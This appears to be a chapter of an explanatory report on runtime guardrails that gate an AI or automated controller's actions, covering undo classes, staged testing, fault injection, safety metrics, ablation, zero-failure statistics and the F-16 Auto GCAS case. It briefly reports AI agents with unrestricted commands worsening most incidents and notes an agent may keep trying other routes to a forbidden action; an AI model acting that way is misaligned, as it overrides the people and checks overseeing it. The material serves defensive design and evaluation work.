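Retrying helped very little unless the agent first cleaned up its failed attempt. The difference is large, though the sample is only thirteen problems. The table measures successful repairs, not harm avoided. The result on the second benchmark is also weaker evidence because in eight problems the agent could clear the fault by restarting programs, which wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

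Undo depends on the type of action. Bindschaedler sorts actions into four classes:

| Class | Example | What the gate does if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restartable | Restarting a program | Runs it again |
| Reversible | Adding servers | Applies the opposite action |
| Compensatable | Moving traffic away from a service | Follows a repair step prepared with the plan |
| Irreversible | Deleting a database table | Nothing, so it blocks the action unless a person authorizes it |

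In live tests on a small set of services, agents with unrestricted commands made 27 of 30 incidents worse. Agents limited to the first three classes made none of 30 worse, and none of another 50 when a second model also reviewed their plans. The tests compared whole designs, so they don't show how much undo contributed. The gate didn't make repairs much faster. The models' reasoning took about 13 seconds, which more than doubled the recovery time for services that normally restart themselves within 10 seconds.

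A sent email, a completed payment, a leaked record and a delivered dose of insulin cannot be undone. A refund or an apology can compensate for some of these, but it doesn't restore the earlier state. STRATUS refuses destructive actions that it can't reverse or converts them into reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. *Kairos* (2026) holds an agent's outgoing effects in a staging area and decides on them when more evidence is available. Railway's 48-hour wait before deleting a volume works in the same way. *Kairos* adds that, as with clipped orders, the gate must tell the agent when it refuses a held effect.

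Even a reversible action may take too long to reverse. Adding back six removed servers, for example, takes up to 180 seconds. The operator can shorten this by moving traffic away from the six servers but leaving them switched on for, say, ten minutes. If response times get worse, the servers can take traffic again within seconds. The fleet saves no money during those ten minutes, and the gate must check the floor again before it switches the servers off.

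Rolling back one controller's action must also leave other controllers' changes in place. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) raises this problem for agents that share a system. Suppose one controller cuts the fleet from 100 servers to 94, and the baseline then adds ten because load is rising, which brings the total to 104. If the gate reverses the cut by restoring the saved count of 100, it removes four servers that the fleet may need. Adding back six servers instead gives 110 and preserves the baseline's increase. A rollback must also pass the same size check as any other action, because reversing an order to add servers removes them, and load may have grown since the order.

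## Testing a guardrail and judging the evidence for it

If a gate never refuses an order, the controller may be good or the gate may have stopped working. Normal operation doesn't show which, so a designer has to test the gate deliberately. A sensible plan starts with tests that can't hurt anyone and gives the controller real authority only at the end.

### From boundary checks to live authority

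The easiest tests try values just inside and just outside each limit. At a load of 3,500, the fleet's gate should allow the removal of 12 of the 100 servers and refuse 13. At a load of 3,501 it should allow only 11, because 4,401/50 is slightly more than 88 and the gate must round up. A gate that rounds to the nearest whole number would pass the test at 3,500 but fail the one at 3,501. The tester should also try orders that make no sense, such as removing −5 servers.

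The size limit is simple enough to test completely. With 100 servers running, there are about 195 million combinations of load (0 to 6,000), age of the reading (0 to 320 seconds) and size of removal (0 to 100), and a computer can check them all. The expected answers should come from a separate program that simulates the fastest rise in load, since a copy of the gate's formula would repeat any mistakes in the original. A pass shows that the code does the calculation correctly, but not that a real server starts within 180 seconds.

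The next stage is to run the gate on recorded loads and orders. A pass shows that the gate would rarely have interfered with normal work. But if the gate refuses an order that originally went through, the rest of the record no longer matches the state the fleet would be in. Hobbs and colleagues, in their framework for testing spacecraft, criticize tests on recorded data for this reason and recommend a simulator that responds to each command. For the server fleet, a simulator can reuse the recorded load, because removing servers doesn't change how many requests arrive, but it has to recalculate response times.

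Realistic tests can reveal faults that simple simulations miss. One team used a neural network to choose where a small satellite should point, and first ran it thousands of times in a simple simulation. The team then ran it on the satellite's type of processor, connected to a more detailed simulator. Ten of these tests showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between them, and that there was an error in how the commands were calculated.

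Fault injection comes third. The tester causes faults on purpose and compares the result with an answer written down beforehand:

| Injected fault | Correct result for the fleet |
|---|---|
| A load reading of 3,500 arrives 60 seconds late | The gate allows at most 6 removals. |
| One of five equally busy zones stops reporting | The gate counts the zone's full load but none of its servers, and the baseline orders 14. |
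| The servers' reading freezes at 3,500 while the load balancer's rises to 4,000 | The gate uses 4,000 and allows at most 2 removals. |
| Two current sources report 1,000 and 3,500 | The gate uses 3,500 and allows at most 12 removals. |
| The controller orders two removals seven times | Six orders pass and the seventh fails. |
| The controller orders 90 removals at once | The gate refuses and alerts someone. |
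| The gate crashes | No removal goes through, but the baseline can still add servers. |

The tester should count the servers still running after each test instead of trusting the gate's reply, because a refused order might reach the fleet by another path. These seven faults also form 21 pairs, which are worth testing because one event can cause two faults. For example, a zone failure can also take down the zone's monitoring. A pass shows only that the gate handles the faults tested, as SOL's safeguards did in Microsoft's tests. Hobbs and colleagues list fault injection as a possible addition to their hardware tests but had not yet done it.

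In *observe-only mode*, the gate receives live orders and records its decision on each one but doesn't enforce it. If the controller is new, the baseline should run the fleet during the test, with the new controller's orders going only to the gate. A pass shows that the gate keeps up with real traffic and refuses few safe orders. It doesn't show how the controller reacts to a refusal, such as whether it sends the same order again. Short trials also tend to miss emergencies. If a dangerous situation arises once a month on average, a two-week trial has about a 63% chance of containing none.

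In the last stage, the designer grants the controller authority in steps. The fleet's controller could start with a floor of 97 servers, then 94, and reach the calculated limit of 88 only after several weeks. Before each step, the designer should write down what would end it, such as any minute in which load exceeds capacity. Passing a step shows that the complete system worked at that level of authority in the conditions that occurred. If the designer later replaces the controller, the gate's limits still hold, but the gate may refuse more of the new controller's actions, so the new controller should go through observe-only mode again.

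### Measuring harm, interference and cost

Six measures cover most of what a designer needs to know:

| Measure | How to calculate it for the fleet |
|---|---|
| Violations | Minutes in which load exceeds capacity, and the requests lost |
| Harm avoided | Requests lost without the gate minus requests lost with it, under the same conditions |
| False refusals | Safe orders refused, as a share of all safe orders |
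| Time in fallback | Share of the time that the baseline is in control |
| Recovery time | Time from the start of a fault until the fleet again has the servers that viability requires |
| Performance lost | Extra server-hours compared with the same controller without a gate |

Violations are rare in a good system, so it helps to count near misses as well. A *silent failure*, as Or defines it, is any approved action that the true state did not permit or that the evidence was too weak to support, whether or not damage follows. Removing one of the 100 servers based on a three-minute-old reading of 3,500 is therefore a silent failure, even if load stays flat.

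Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, suggest further measures for comparing two gates on the same controller, including how long each gate is in control, how much it changes the commands, how close to the limit it intervenes, and how large a region it leaves to the controller.

The number of refused actions is easy to collect but doesn't measure safety. Suppose a controller sends 10,000 orders in a month, of which 20 are unsafe, and two gates judge the same orders:

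| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders refused | 500 | 30 |
| Unsafe orders refused | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Safe orders refused | 488 of 9,980 (4.9%) | 11 of 9,980 (0.1%) |

Gate A refuses far more orders but is worse in both respects. The number of refusals also rises when the controller gets worse. A single order that is refused and resent every 15 seconds adds 240 refusals an hour, and half of the edge-network governor's 38 refusals were for malformed commands.

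Even the number of unsafe orders refused overstates the harm avoided. An order that leaves 80 servers at a load of 3,500 causes an overload only if load passes 4,000 before replacements start. If that happens one time in ten, refusing 19 such orders prevents about two overloads.

Reviewers have to check approved orders as well as refused ones to find a gate's mistakes. Gate A approved 9,500 orders, including 8 unsafe ones, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain none of the 8. Sampling more heavily from orders that came close to a limit or relied on old data is more efficient, as long as the estimate of the overall rate of unsafe approvals corrects for the uneven sampling.

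### Removing one safeguard at a time

Comparing a fully guarded system with an unguarded one shows what all the safeguards achieve together, but not which of them mattered. To learn that, the tester repeats the same faults with one safeguard switched off and everything else unchanged, an experiment called *ablation*. If violations rise, that safeguard was preventing them. If the only change is fewer false refusals, the safeguard may not be worth keeping. Google's 2018 account of its cooling system listed eight safeguards but reported no such test.

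Ablation can mislead when two safeguards cover the same fault. Suppose the servers' load reading is stuck at 1,000 while the true load stays at 3,500. The controller removes as many of the 100 servers as it can, and staff stop it after two minutes. The gate always enforces its floor, but the tester can switch off the comparison with the load balancer's count and the limit of six removals a minute:

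| Comparison of sources | Rate limit | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 88 |
| Off | On | 88 |
| On | Off | 88 |
| Off | Off | 38 |

Switching off either safeguard alone changes nothing, so each looks useless. With both off, the fleet can handle only 1,900 requests per second, and 46% of requests go unanswered. The tester should also remove safeguards in pairs when they protect against the same fault. For six safeguards, testing the complete system and each single removal takes 7 conditions. Adding every pair brings the total to 22, compared with 64 for every possible combination.

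These experiments belong in a simulator or on a test system. A live gate can provide some of the same information if every check evaluates every order, even after an earlier check has refused it. An order that only one check refused would have passed without that check. This method can't show what the controller would have done next if those orders had passed.

### What a clean record proves

If a gate fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

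$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For more than about 30 trials, *p* is close to 3/*n*.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The effect of these miss rates depends on how often the controller proposes an unsafe order. If it proposes one a week, a gate that misses 24% of them lets one through about once a month, while a gate that misses 1% lets one through about once every two years.

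The formula applies only to trials drawn at random from the situations the gate will face. Suppose a gate always catches the 90% of unsafe orders that are obviously too large, but always misses the other 10%, which belong to long runs of small orders. A tester who tries only oversized orders can run 300 tests without a failure and conclude that the gate misses at most 1% of unsafe orders, when it misses 10%. Three hundred random trials would almost certainly have exposed the fault, though 11 would have missed it 31% of the time. Because ARBITER's 11 attacks were chosen rather than drawn at random, its perfect score doesn't support even the weak 24% figure.

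*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a guardrail on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The guardrail repeatedly predicts what would happen if a prepared recovery maneuver began now. As the aircraft nears a limit, the guardrail increasingly blends that maneuver into the pilot's commands. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and location, and none succeeded.

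If the 14 scenarios had been random and independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%. Scenarios on the same flight share an aircraft, its settings and the weather, so each flight might be better counted as one trial, which raises the figure to 45%. Neither figure is a valid bound, since the team chose the scenarios. The tests are still useful, because someone trying to break a limit will usually find a fault sooner than random trials would. Testers need both deliberate attacks to find faults and random samples to estimate how often the gate fails.

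If the gate fails once in 300 trials and the designer fixes that fault, repeating the same trials shows that the fix works, but a new bound on the failure rate requires new trials.

### Auto GCAS: a guardrail with a record of lives saved

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects F-16 pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the danger has passed.

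According to a 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system required it first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions. Pilots can switch the system off, and one said during its development that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. If a false alarm led one pilot in ten to switch it off, that share would fall to about 88%.

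Auto GCAS avoids unnecessary recoveries, or *nuisance*, by waiting until an alert pilot would already have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited and still cleared the ground. From these results, they set a criterion that counts a recovery as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds left.

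*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) defines the ideal more strictly. The recovery must use the strongest permitted command, and the aircraft's lowest point must just touch a safety zone above the ground. A gentler maneuver would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still have recovered unaided.

Waiting this long leaves little room for error, so the system depends on accurate data. A navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground. It therefore checks its supporting systems and does not act if one of them has failed. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety margins and less protection.

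Shapiro's Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery* reports that the research laboratory's tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the failure rate under those test conditions would be below 0.18%. Counting each flight as one trial raises the upper bound to 2.9%.

The system was ready long before it entered service in 2014. The program had stopped in the 1990s because of an analysis of past crashes. In 2003, Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis and found that it had not accounted for flying hours. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated. His finding helped revive the program.

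Published counts of saves differ. In July 2021, AFRL credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, and a later, undated AFRL page gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) also gives 11 aircraft but quotes a count of 15 people. Some F-16s carry two people, which may explain part of the difference. The latest figure, from December 2, 2026, is at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor gave this figure while announcing a contract to equip Israel's F-16s. Galaor heads the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system.

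This evidence is unusually strong because it is fairly clear what would have happened without each save. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as the instructor was shouting over the radio for the third time. The student would very likely have died without the system. When a cloud gate refuses an action, it is usually much less clear what would have happened otherwise. Auto GCAS has also worked under real conditions for 12 years, on more than 600 aircraft by 2016, and it records every activation.

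A count of saves still leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that were unnecessary. To estimate the system's full effect, an analyst would compare crash rates per flying hour with and without it, allowing for changes in aircraft and missions.

The result also may not carry over to other controllers. Engineers know how an F-16 flies, the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and one familiar maneuver works in nearly every case. Recovery takes seconds, so Auto GCAS can wait until almost the last moment. The server fleet needs up to three minutes to recover, and its load changes constantly. For an agent that sends emails, nobody can calculate the last safe moment, and a sent message can't be taken back. Auto GCAS also supervises a pilot who wants to avoid the ground, whereas an AI agent may keep trying other ways to complete a forbidden action.

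### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A limit holds in every case the model covers. | Whether the real system matches the model |
| Simulation | How each safeguard performs across many conditions, including dangerous ones | Whether the real system responds in the same way |
| Fault injection | How the actual software responds to particular faults | How common those faults are, and which others exist |
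| Field results | How the whole system performs in real conditions | How it handles rare events, and which safeguard deserves the credit |
| Accident report | That a failure can happen, and how its causes combined | How often it happens, and how often safeguards prevented it |

No row can replace the others, but each can guide work on the rest. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that proofs about separate parts don't establish that the whole system is safe, because information and assumptions can get lost where the parts meet. They propose using formal constraints to choose tests, then correcting the formal model based on the failures found. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test this method.

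For the fleet, the proof that 88 servers are enough depends on the 180-second recovery time, so that number needs evidence from the field. Suppose the operator has 300 independent records of server starts, and every server was ready in time. By the zero-failure formula, up to 1% of servers could still be late. When the baseline orders 12 at once, the chance that at least one is late could be as high as 11%. Ordering one extra server reduces the chance of having fewer than 12 in time to about 0.7%, provided the delays are independent. The extra server would not protect against a fault that slows every new server at once, so the tester should inject that fault too.

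Accident reports are a good source of faults to use in tests. A test based on the DynamoDB outage could delay an approved action until it is out of date, and one based on the Lion Air crash could repeat a permitted command many times. A single report can justify adding a test or a safeguard, but it can't show that the safeguard will reduce the overall number of accidents.

### What published studies leave out

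Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed 1,794 studies of reliability and scaling in cloud and related systems, including AI agents. The abstracts of 791 (44%) didn't make clear what kind of test the researchers used. Of the other 1,003, 66.2% used prototypes or test systems, 18.0% used simulations, and only 15.8% used production data or described systems in real use. Studies of robots and edge computing relied mainly on simulations and test systems.

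These figures are approximate. Balasubramanian worked alone and used a language model to apply the criteria to titles and abstracts. Most of the studies are not about guardrails. In a check, the main search found only 21 of the 62 relevant studies that an earlier search had turned up.

In a review of eleven research areas relevant to guardrails for robots and vehicles, Or found that none provides a complete check between a learned model and the machine it controls. The review recommends judging guardrails by the quality of their interventions, since a robot can complete its task even after the guardrail has approved several unsafe actions. The review contains no experiments, and Or published it as head of the company STATE16.

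Individual studies have similar gaps. The tests of ARBITER and the edge-network governor didn't establish how many refusals were false. The paper on the spacecraft framework left the results for its own guardrail to a later paper.

Much of the production evidence also comes from the operators themselves. AWS, Cloudflare and Railway wrote the accounts of their own outages, and Google's staff reported the energy savings from its cooling system. Balasubramanian's categories separate production evidence from laboratory tests but don't separate operators' own results from outside evaluations.

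Operators have records that nobody else can see and often admit embarrassing mistakes in their reports, but they choose what to publish. For example, outsiders can't check whether AWS's limits on removing servers are strict enough, because AWS didn't publish the numbers. Public authorities investigated Lion Air and Knight Capital, and published details a company might have preferred to omit, such as Knight's neglected warning emails. Few cloud outages get that kind of investigation. An operator can partly make up for the lack of one by letting an outside team choose the faults to inject, and by publishing the number of trials, the false refusals and the time in fallback along with the successes.
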